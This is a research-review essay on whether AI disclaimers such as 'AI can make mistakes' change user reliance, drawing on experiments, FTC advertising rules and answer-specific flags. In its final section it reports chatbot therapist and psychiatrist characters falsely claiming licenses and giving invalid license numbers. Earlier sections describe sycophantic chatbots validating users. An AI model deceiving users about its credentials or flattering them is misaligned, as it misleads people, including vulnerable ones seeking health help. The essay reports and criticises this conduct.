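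Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The estimate is too imprecise to be as conclusive as the title suggests. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a change in the two groups, was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. If the true rate without a warning is 15.3%, that interval covers rates with a warning from roughly 8% to 32%, so the experiment can't rule out that the warning halved or doubled the rate of changes.

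A warning also could do little to reduce the students' reliance on ChatGPT, since they already kept their own diagnosis about 85% of the time. Researchers often measure advice-taking on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). These students averaged 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice experiments. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's credibility with the students was already near its minimum. People who usually do what a chatbot suggests might react differently to a warning.

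The experiment also doesn't show whether the students used the advice well, because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The warning may have had some effect on students who kept their diagnosis. Of those who saw it, 60% explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. That difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). If the difference is real, the warning made some students think harder about a decision they would have made anyway.

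### How to measure appropriate reliance

A warning should make people reject bad advice without also making them reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, use measures that separate the two. They consider only cases in which a person's first answer differs from the advice, because otherwise the person has nothing to decide. Each of these cases has one of four outcomes:

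| | The advice would improve the answer | The advice would not improve it |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct reliance on the AI | Over-reliance |
| The person keeps the first answer | Under-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

The first measure, relative LLM reliance, is the share of good advice that people follow. The second, relative self-reliance, is the share of bad advice that they reject. The appropriate reliance ratio is the rate at which people follow good advice divided by the rate at which they follow bad advice. A ratio of 1 means they follow both equally often, as they would if they could not tell good advice from bad. A higher ratio means they distinguish the two better.

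A warning can make people trust a system less without helping them tell good advice from bad. Suppose people receive 100 pieces of good advice and 100 pieces of bad advice, and follow 60 of the good and 50 of the bad. The ratio of the two rates is 1.2. If a warning reduces both rates by a third, people follow 40 pieces of good advice and about 33 pieces of bad advice, and the ratio is still 1.2.

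A company could truthfully report that its warning had cut over-reliance by a third, even though people would now make the right choice in about 107 of the 200 cases, slightly fewer than the 110 before. If 180 of the 200 pieces of advice were good, right choices would fall from 118 to about 85. The ratio would be 1.2 in all these situations, so interpreting it requires knowing how often the system is right.

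### A fixed disclaimer on logic questions and jars of beans

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 online workers in the United States. Each answered two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong about half the time, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the model was.

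One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw the same disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice, written in the chatbot's voice, reminding them to verify the information because the chatbot might not know their full situation. For the remaining groups, the researchers either highlighted words the model was uncertain about or left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the reasoning.

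On a logic question, people counted as following the advice if they switched to its answer. On an estimate, they could also move part of the way toward the advice. The weight of advice measures this as the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 300, reads advice of 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of 0.5. Bo and colleagues calculated the results with three cutoffs for what counts as following. Each pair of figures in the table lists people without the disclaimer first, then those with it.

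| What counts as following the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Appropriate reliance ratio | p-value for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: switching to its answer | 66%, 71% | 56%, 44% | 1.17, 1.62 | 0.04 |
| Estimates: any real move toward it | 91%, 91% | 85%, 78% | 1.07, 1.17 | 0.2 |
| Estimates: moving more than halfway | 80%, 74% | 61%, 53% | 1.32, 1.38 | 0.4 |
| Estimates: moving almost all the way | 47%, 39% | 32%, 21% | 1.45, 1.91 | 0.2 |

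The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the disclaimer had no effect. On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed bad advice less often and good advice slightly more often, which is what a warning should achieve. Of the three interventions, only the disclaimer produced a statistically significant improvement in the ratio. It also added hardly any time, whereas leaving out the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice for the jars.

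This result is encouraging but needs replication. The researchers compared the ratio for three interventions in four ways, twelve comparisons in all. If no intervention had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05. The comparisons overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a single p-value of 0.04 is weak support. Leaving out the answer raised the ratio almost as much, to 1.54, with a p-value of 0.09, so the disclaimer's apparent advantage over that design could easily be chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many logic questions they finally got right.

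Based on the estimates, the disclaimer seems mostly to have made people more cautious. Measured by the middle cutoff, they followed less bad advice but also less good advice. If half the advice were good, as in the experiment, the share of right decisions would rise from 59.5% to 60.5%. If nine-tenths were good, it would fall from about 76% to 71%. The underlying differences are too small to be sure of, but they show how an experiment in which half the advice is bad can make a warning look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. People who ask a current model ordinary questions get wrong answers much less often than that.

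The setting differed from ordinary use in other ways too. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so those who saw the disclaimer telling them to verify the advice could only reconsider it on their own. Unlike people who ask a chatbot first, all participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and the researchers acknowledge that this step may itself reduce over-reliance.

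### Less trust, but the same influence

In some experiments a warning changed what people thought of the AI but not what they did with its output. For *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. They divided 603 people into six groups. One group read the article with ChatGPT named as its author, and another read the same article followed by ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes.

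The notice had no significant effect on how much readers trusted AI in general or how strongly they agreed with the article's claims. For agreement, the analysis found moderate evidence that the notice had no effect, which is a stronger result than failing to find one. Before reading the article, a third group read a 174-word explanation of why AI systems produce biased and false statements. These readers trusted AI less, but the article influenced them just as much.

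Spearing and colleagues suggest that the readers may not have known enough economics to find the flaws in the argument. This is plausible, since a reader who knows that AI can be wrong still has to work out which sentence is wrong. But the experiment used one article on a disputed policy, and people may be less willing to change their views about taxes than their beliefs about a train time.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives in a live conversation with a chatbot, which they had instructed to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified. Each person sent eight messages. One group saw no notice. The others saw one of three banners above the chat for the whole conversation: an identity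 notice, a warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The identity notice had no detectable effect on any measure. This is the closest thing here to a test of the permanent written notice that Connecticut will accept from companion chatbots, but the participants had signed up for a study with a chatbot and were unlikely to mistake it for a person. An eight-message chat also can't show whether a notice helps someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for months.

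Both warnings about flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their ratings of its objectivity, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw a warning were about as convinced that they had been right in the conflict as those who saw none, and no more willing to apologize or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them. If flattery works through those feelings, a warning about the chatbot's objectivity may not change its effect.

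Before collecting data, the team set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. The two flattery warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, but the confidence intervals extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so a small but worthwhile effect on that belief is still possible. For willingness to make amends, the results rule out a benefit of 0.15 from the longest warning, but not quite from the shorter one.

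These banners resemble the permanent warnings that the state attorneys general requested. They are more informative than "AI can make mistakes" because they specify how the chatbot misleads, but users still had to work out whether it was flattering them at that moment.

### A warning that made false answers less believable

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence for general notices. In the study, 419 people saw 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained subtle inventions and six contained obvious ones. In one answer, the subtle version replaced "white" with a pale violet hue, and the obvious version with neon green. For about half the participants, every answer came with a notice that the responses might contain inaccurate information.

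People who saw the notice gave the false answers lower accuracy ratings than people who didn't, but rated the true answers about the same. They also clicked "dislike" more often. The notice seems to have made people look more closely at the answers rather than doubt them all equally, as people did in the example where they followed both kinds of advice a third less often.

The effect was small. Whether an answer was true, subtly false or obviously false accounted for about 59% of the variation in ratings that remained after the other factors, while the difference between the notice's effects on true and false answers accounted for about 1%. The task also made the notice more likely to work, because the researchers asked people to judge the accuracy of every answer, whereas someone planning a trip may never ask whether an answer is accurate. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so suspicion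 was usually correct. The notice did not significantly change how often people clicked "like" or "share", the actions that could spread a false answer.

Telling people to be skeptical can also backfire. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four small experiments, with 131 people in total, in which participants classified images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. For part of the session, the advice became much worse. Participants who had first read an instruction to stay skeptical and review each piece of advice did no better than those given neutral instructions, and if anything did worse. The instruction came at the outset, the placement preferred in advertising law, and was more forceful than most chatbot notices. But the advice was only a label, without reasons or sources, so skeptical participants had little to review except the image.

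Evidence is particularly weak on health advice, the subject of Google's label. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and rashes. With a disclaimer, the share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89%, depending on the answer. Without one, it ranged from 41% to about 88%. The researchers didn't randomize the order or keep the disclaimers' wording constant, and the answers differed in quality. The 89% came from an answer that dismissed heartburn as never dangerous, which most participants recognized as wrong. They may have wanted a second opinion because the advice was bad, whether or not they read the disclaimer.

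### Experiments on position

None of the larger experiments tested the same warning in different places. Bo and colleagues put theirs at the end of the answer and got their best result on the logic questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues used a banner above the chat and changed only opinions. The experiments also differed in their wording, tasks and kinds of error, so they don't show that the end of an answer is the better place. Putting the disclaimer there is still interesting, because anyone who reads the whole answer also reads the disclaimer.

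*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small survey, varied the position of disclaimers. In it, 52 people each read about ten short paragraphs about finance, health or AI, and together they produced 378 sets of ratings. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small or bold print at the end, or a banner at the top. People rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion from 1 to 5.

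| Position of the disclaimer | Average rating of its influence |
|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 3.12 |
| Small print at the end | 3.23 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |
| Bold print at the end | 3.40 |

The differences between positions were not statistically significant. The measure itself also seems flawed, because people who saw no disclaimer (first row) still rated its influence at 3.12 on average, above the middle of the scale. They may have been thinking of a disclaimer on an earlier paragraph or giving a general opinion of the text. Either way, the ratings are weak evidence of a particular disclaimer's effect.

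The banner was also less prominent than it might have been. Todkar removed a red border from an early version after a pilot because it was visually distracting. That was reasonable for a readable survey, but a regulator that wants a notice to be hard to miss may want it to be somewhat distracting.

Todkar also reports that some people took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. If this were common, a more prominent caveat could do harm. The larger experiments provide little evidence of this effect. ChatGPT's notice did not raise readers' trust in Spearing and colleagues' experiment, and the flattery warnings lowered trust.

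Users can miss a notice even when it appears inside a chatbot's reply. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an experiment where a chatbot worked advertising into its answers and marked it with a disclosure modeled on Google's label for sponsored search results. Of the 60 participants who had the disclosure, 27 noticed it, four clicked on it, and the other 29, about half, did neither. A sponsorship label isn't a caveat about accuracy, but the result shows that there can be plenty of room for better placement to get more people to notice.

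A convincing test would randomly assign users to see the same caveat in different places, give them mostly correct answers with a few errors, let them look things up, and record what they check. If a better position raised the share of users who act on the caveat from 13% to 24%, as in the earlier example with invented rates, the study would need about 190 people per position to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the extra people who notice the caveat care less about it, and the share rises only to 17%, the study would need about 1,250 people per position. AI companies could find that many users within minutes.

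### Habituation

A notice may stop working as people get used to it, and general notices are especially prone to this because they never change. But the experiments on AI warnings were short. Kıyak's medical students assessed three cases, Bo's participants answered four questions, and the conversations about personal conflicts lasted eight messages.

Bo and colleagues raise the problem of "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. They expect a fixed disclaimer to work best for new users or in products that people use only occasionally, and they suggest varying it or showing it only when errors are especially likely. They did not test any of this. Todkar suspects habituation because the top banner got the lowest influence rating on the paragraphs about AI, at 3.11. But paragraphs about AI without any disclaimer got 3.12, so the ratings can't show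 whether people ignored the banner.

Slight evidence suggests that habituation isn't immediate. Nahar's participants saw the same notice 18 times in a session that typically lasted about 16 minutes, and it still affected their average ratings. However, they were paid to judge accuracy, which probably kept the notice relevant. A person who sees it under every reply for a year doesn't have that incentive to keep reading it.

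A notice may stop working because users no longer pay attention to it, or because they still see it but have learned that it seldom matters. Suppose one answer in 20 is wrong and checking an answer takes two minutes. A user who checks everything spends an average of 40 minutes for each error found. That could be worthwhile for drug doses but not for dinner recipes, so a sensible person might stop checking recipes while still fully aware of the notice. One respondent to the survey by Kelley and colleagues checked AI results at first but became more trusting after using AI for a long time. Others said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI to save time.

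If users have stopped noticing a warning, a company might regain their attention by changing its color, wording or position. If they have learned from experience that checking is rarely worth the effort, a new color won't help much, and the company would have to make checking quicker or give the warning less often and with better reason.

Kelley and colleagues advise companies to avoid repeating vague warnings about mistakes, at least to regular users, and to explain specifically how to check. They accept that beginners may need more frequent reminders. The advice fits the concern about habituation, but it is based on which phrases people liked, not on what they did after reading them. Three of the five authors work for Google, which has to decide how prominently to warn its own users.

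### The easiest measure to deploy

General warnings are popular partly because a company can write one sentence and show it with every answer, without working out which answers are likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues found in their review that these warnings are easy to deploy but have weak effects. They see more promise in warnings that identify where a system tends to fail, though the evidence for those is also limited.

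Only three of the 18 studies in the review tested a general warning, those by Kıyak and colleagues, Bo and colleagues, and Spearing and colleagues. Counting the review as a fourth piece of evidence would therefore count the same results twice. The review also leaves out the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, whose results were more favorable to warnings.

A warning might change users' skepticism, verification, or reliance. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, even if this doesn't reveal the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the user's decision. A warning can increase skepticism without changing the other two. For example, the 174-word explanation of AI's weaknesses made readers more skeptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the article.

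According to the review's table, all three studies of general warnings examined reliance and none examined verification, so they can't show whether people ignored the warning, decided that checking was too much trouble, or checked and missed the error. Placing the warning more prominently could help with the first problem but would do little about the other two.

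## General notices compared with warnings about a particular answer

A notice that appears with every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes," doesn't help users choose which answers to check, because it is the same under a pancake recipe as under a drug dose. A company could instead show an answer-specific warning, or flag, only on answers it judges more likely to be wrong. How useful the flags are depends on how well they separate wrong answers from right ones.

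### What a flag adds

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. If all 1,000 have a notice, an answer with the notice still has a 5% chance of being wrong. Now suppose the company replaces the notice with a flag that marks 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance that an answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 40 in 135, about 30% |
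| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 10 in 865, about 1% |

The flag is informative because a wrong answer is eight times as likely as a right one to get it. The odds of an error are 1 to 19 for any answer and eight times that, 8 to 19, for a flagged one. A general notice is equally likely to appear on wrong and right answers, so it doesn't change the odds, even if the company gets more people to see it by enlarging it or moving it to the top of the screen.

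Flags also save time. If each check takes two minutes, as in the earlier example, a user who checks only the flagged answers spends less than seven minutes per error found, instead of 40. But about 70% of the flagged answers are right, and that share grows as models improve. If only 1% of answers were wrong and the flag worked equally well, about 93% of flagged answers would be right, and users might learn to ignore the flag too.

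The main risk of flagging particular answers is that users may take the absence of a flag as a sign that an answer is safe. Suppose 50 answers are wrong and 40 of them are flagged. With only a general notice, users spot ten of the errors on their own and follow the other 40. With flags, if they check every flagged answer and trust all the rest, they follow only ten wrong answers. But if only 10% of the errors were flagged, the same behavior would lead them to follow 45, five more than with the general notice.

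### Answers that begin with "I'm not sure"

To place flags well, a company has to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. The estimate could come from the model itself, which can begin a doubtful answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". This works only if the model's internal confidence matches how often it is right and its wording matches that confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examines the second condition.

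*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) summarized earlier research in which models were often overconfident and the doubt they expressed was a poor guide to their errors. That research is weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026. But a more accurate model won't necessarily give better warnings about particular answers, since a model that is right 99% of the time could sound just as sure when it is wrong.

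Kim's team then tested how people respond to such phrases. They asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but"). The table shows the estimated share of questions that people answered correctly.

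| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy, while the smaller improvement from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges seem to have helped by prompting people to check. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Because half the answers were wrong, extra checking was often useful. It would be useful much less often with a system that is wrong one time in 20, unless the hedges were on the answers most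 likely to be wrong.

The experiment also allows an exploratory check of whether people trust a wrong answer more when it has no warning. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people answered correctly 43.6% of the time in the first-person group and 32.8% in the impersonal group, compared with 33.0% among people who never saw a hedge. These results show no clear sign of extra trust. However, unhedged answers in the experiment were no safer than hedged ones, so participants could not learn to trust them more. Users of an accurate flag would quickly learn that unflagged answers are safer, and only then might they place extra trust in the wrong ones.

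Companies may have a commercial reason to avoid hedging. People who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system in future at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 without hedges.

The exact wording of an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". A model could therefore convey several degrees of doubt if its wording matched how likely it was to be right, but one that expressed certainty too freely would lead people to accept its errors.

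Marking a model's uncertainty in more detail doesn't always make readers more cautious. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment that compared finer and coarser markings. Marking individual tokens (words or word fragments) led people to agree with the AI more often. It also made them more confident in their own final answers than one of the coarser markings did. Readers may have assumed that the unmarked words were reliable, just as they might trust a wrong answer that has no warning.

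### Describing where a system fails

A developer can also test a system to find its weak spots, and base warnings on those results instead of the system's confidence in each answer. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such warnings with 225 online workers in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Each person classified 30 hotel reviews (as genuine or fake), 30 satellite images or 30 bird photographs. Some worked alone and some saw an AI's suggestions. A third group saw the same suggestions, with a description wherever the AI was weak, such as a statement that it was 20% accurate for this type of item.

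The researchers controlled the suggestions so that the AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but on only three of the ten in its weak categories. The descriptions therefore marked seven of the eight errors and three of the 22 right suggestions, so they were about as accurate as the flag in the example. Because the AI made so many errors, 70% of the marked suggestions were wrong, compared with 30% in the example.

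People who saw the descriptions classified reviews and birds significantly more accurately than people who worked alone. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher in any of the three tasks than that of people who had the AI without descriptions. Blanchard and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they cite this experiment as evidence that descriptions improved checking and reliance across three domains. With only about 25 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

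The descriptions helped most with two similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse on these birds than people who worked alone, and the description removed that disadvantage. People who knew that the AI confused the two could look at the photograph again and decide for themselves.

The reviews were harder to judge, and descriptions didn't significantly improve accuracy on the marked ones. In the category of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right only 20% of the time. Since every review was either genuine or fake, anyone who reversed those suggestions would have been right 80% of the time, but apparently few people did. So even a warning that includes a number and appears beside the suggestion it concerns can fail if people don't see how to act on it.

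Cabrera and colleagues also observed that people relied more on the AI where no description appeared, although they reported no significant difference in accuracy on those items between people with and without descriptions. Greater reliance was mostly sensible there, since the AI was right 95% of the time. But successful flags could make the remaining errors, about one in 20 unmarked suggestions, harder to catch.

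### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Some features of an answer can help users judge it even without a warning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, from a set of 12, with answers from a fictional chatbot. Some answers were right and others wrong, and they varied in whether they included an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot.

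| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People shown only the chatbot's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a good warning should, although people clicked on a source in fewer than 30% of cases. Sources helped less when the answer also had an explanation.

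*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) similarly reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making them better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When a chatbot puts "AI can make mistakes" under four fluent paragraphs, the length of the answer may therefore raise the confidence that the notice is meant to lower.

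Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves, which could warn users of the error. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the chatbot answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on wrong answers with such contradictions, which appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and none of the 12 for right answers.

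If those proportions held generally, a company that flagged every contradiction would raise no false alarms but would miss three-quarters of the errors. In the example with 1,000 answers, the chance of an error in an unflagged answer would fall only from 5% to about 4%. A user could safely reject a flagged answer but would have to treat the rest almost as cautiously as before. But the sample is small, and contradictions may be rarer in ordinary use because the researchers had asked a model to justify wrong answers.

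### The disclaimers that left medical answers

Sharma and colleagues found that the share of medical answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model they tested to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. Of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included a disclaimer, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in about 2% of answers. The researchers ran their tests between February and April 2025, and companies have since replaced the models several times.

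A disclaimer that appears in only some answers could work as a flag if models included it where an error was more likely or more dangerous, but these models mostly did not. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of those about mental health, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions. Users who took a missing disclaimer as reassurance would therefore have been reassured most often when asking about drugs.

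Models matched disclaimers to risk more closely with medical images, including them significantly more often for high-risk images, such as mammograms that suggested cancer, than for low-risk ones. Models that diagnosed images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. That may be reasonable if fewer of their answers need one, but Sharma and colleagues point out that even a very accurate model doesn't replace a doctor. The size of the decline in disclaimers for images is uncertain because the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It puts the 2025 average at 1.05%, but gives rates between 26% and 69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of only four models from that year.

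Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. A statement in every answer that the model isn't a doctor would still be a general notice. Most of the benefit would come from the adaptation, for example adding "call an emergency number now" to an answer about chest pain.

### "Results not typical"

Advertisers have long used general caveats too. An advertisement for a diet program might feature a customer who lost 60 pounds, with "results not typical" in small print. The FTC's 1980 guides on endorsements let advertisers who featured an unusually successful customer disclose either the results that people generally achieve or the limited relevance of that customer's experience to others. Many chose the second option, which required no data.

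In a report for the FTC, *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication*, Hastak and Mazis (2003) tested whether stronger versions of that disclaimer worked. They showed 200 dietary supplement users, most aged 60 or over, material about a new supplement. Most received a booklet with 18 enthusiastic testimonials. Some booklets had no disclaimer, and others had one of four, printed in bold, 14-point type in a box at the bottom of every page. One of the strongest ended, "You are not likely to have similar results."

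None of the four disclaimers significantly reduced the share of people who expected typical users to benefit. Without a disclaimer, 71% thought the supplement would ease breathing problems in at least half the people who tried it. With one, 71% to 76% thought so. Only one of the 132 people who had seen a disclaimer mentioned it when describing the booklet's message. The groups had only about 35 people each, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

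Better placement would not have solved the whole problem. Of the 29 people who had seen the longest version of the disclaimer, 14 could describe it correctly when the researchers asked directly about a disclaimer. But 28 thought the supplement would increase energy in at least half of its users, so at least 13 people remembered the disclaimer and still expected typical users to benefit.

The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2008), a notice of proposed changes, describes a second study, which compared the disclaimer with a statement of the average result. People saw a weight-loss advertisement with customers who had lost 48 to 72 pounds. The table shows how many thought it conveyed that at least half of new users would lose 48 pounds or more. The figures exclude the 3.1% who gave that answer after seeing an advertisement without any numbers.

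| Disclosure in the advertisement | Share who expected such results to be common |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The results come from a few people and are unlikely for others | 19.5% |
| The average user loses 10 pounds | 0.1% |

The disclaimer removed about two-fifths of the misunderstanding, while stating the average removed nearly all of it. Readers who learn only that 60 pounds isn't typical still have to guess what is, and they may guess 50 when the average is 10.

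Weight-loss companies objected that customers see such testimonials as inspiration and know their own results may differ. The FTC replied that a truthful testimonial can still mislead, and noted that two of the companies had given no quantitative evidence for their view. In the final version, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009), which took effect that December, the FTC removed the protection for disclaimers. It asked advertisers with unrepresentative testimonials to disclose clearly and conspicuously what consumers can generally expect, and to have evidence for it. According to the law firm Proskauer's summary, the FTC did not rule out that a strong disclaimer could work in a particular advertisement.

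### An expected result for AI

The guides already apply to an AI company that advertises with a customer's story. If a customer says that a coding agent built a working app in an hour, but most customers need a week, "results may vary" is unlikely to be enough. The company would have to disclose the usual time or use a more typical customer's story.

The same idea applied to limitation statements would replace "AI can make mistakes" with an expected error rate. A medical chatbot might state, "In our October tests, 6 in 100 answers about drug interactions contained an error that could affect treatment." This is more informative than the usual notice because it names a task and lets a reader decide whether a 6% risk justifies calling a pharmacist.

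The average in the weight-loss study described a single outcome that every customer cared about. An overall error rate for a general-purpose chatbot would be much less useful, because the chatbot does thousands of different tasks. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are about everyday matters and 1% of them are wrong, while 200 are about case law and 21% of them are wrong. The overall rate is 5%, which is five times too high for someone who asks about everyday matters and about four times too low for someone who asks about case law.

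Separate rates for each task would work almost like a flag. In this example, a warning on answers about case law would cover 42 of the 50 errors and only about 17% of the right answers. The banner that DeepSeek agreed to show in Italy for legal, medical and financial questions is also tied to topics, but it gives no rate, and it covers topics where errors do more harm, not necessarily where they are more common. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared users' scrutiny of different kinds of content, so it is unclear how much a topic alone changes people's behavior.

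Even a rate for a single task is hard to state in one sentence. The company has to decide what counts as an error, which was also the problem with Pieces' "severe hallucination rate". It also has to choose test questions, and real users may leave out details that its testers included. A short question about two common drugs may be much safer than a long conversation about six. The makers of a diet program can usually rely on last year's results, but when the company changes its model, it has to repeat the tests or stop using the old number.

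These difficulties are greatest for an all-purpose chatbot. A company whose product answers questions about one airline's fares, or prepares one kind of tax return, can draw test cases from its own records and publish a rate that applies to nearly every customer.

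## Where the comparison with advertising fails

An airline that publishes an error rate for its fare assistant writes that sentence itself and decides where it goes. It doesn't write the assistant's answers, and some of them may contradict the sentence. The case for borrowing placement rules from advertising law rests on three premises, which lead to the conclusion in the last line:

1. The seller writes the whole message in advance.
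2. Nothing the consumer sees or hears after the disclosure undoes it.
3. The person who sees the disclosure is the person who makes the decision.
4. So a rule about the disclosure's position can control what the consumer understands.

All three premises hold for the Frost-a-tron, the picnic cooler in the FTC staff's mock advertisement. The company finishes the page before anyone visits it, and the shopper who reads the warning about hot days is usually the buyer. The cooler also can't contradict that warning after the sale, whereas a chatbot's answers can contradict the warnings its users were shown.

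### Therapist characters under a fiction notice

Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. Twenty-two consumer, privacy and labor groups asked the FTC, state attorneys general and state licensing boards in June 2025 to investigate it and a similar service from Meta. Their complaint, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), describes a Character.AI character named "Therapist", with 46 million interactions and the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy). A notice in smaller text stated that the character was "not a real person or licensed professional". The notice appeared only during the first few messages, and the company left it out of the emails it sent to bring users back.

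A placement rule could have fixed the small type, the disappearing notice and the emails, but not what the chatbot wrote next. When a tester asked whether it was licensed, it claimed two counseling credentials. Asked for a license number, it said its code of ethics forbade sharing one. Neither Character.AI's employees nor the user who created the character wrote that answer.

The groups also created their own trauma therapist chatbot and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. The chatbot still claimed a North Carolina license and gave a license number, which the groups could not find in the state board's lookup tool. On Meta's service, a short notice that some messages may be inaccurate scrolled out of sight after the first few messages. The chatbot there claimed licenses in Washington, D.C., New York and Maryland, then in 33 more jurisdictions.

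Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the service for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot brought up depression, offered an assessment, and claimed to hold a Pennsylvania license, giving a number that the department says is invalid.

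A Character.AI spokesperson told NPR that there are "prominent disclaimers in every chat", according to Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026). The disclaimers remind users that a character is not a real person and that they should treat everything it says as fiction. Futurism reports that this notice appears at the foot of each chat. If it stays there, a placement rule could hardly improve its position, but the chatbot's false license number appears just above it.

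The fiction defense has some merit. "You are her patient" reads like a stage direction, and the investigator had set up a character of his own before he started. An actor who plays a surgeon isn't practicing medicine, and people who write medical dramas with a chatbot want the doctor to stay in character.

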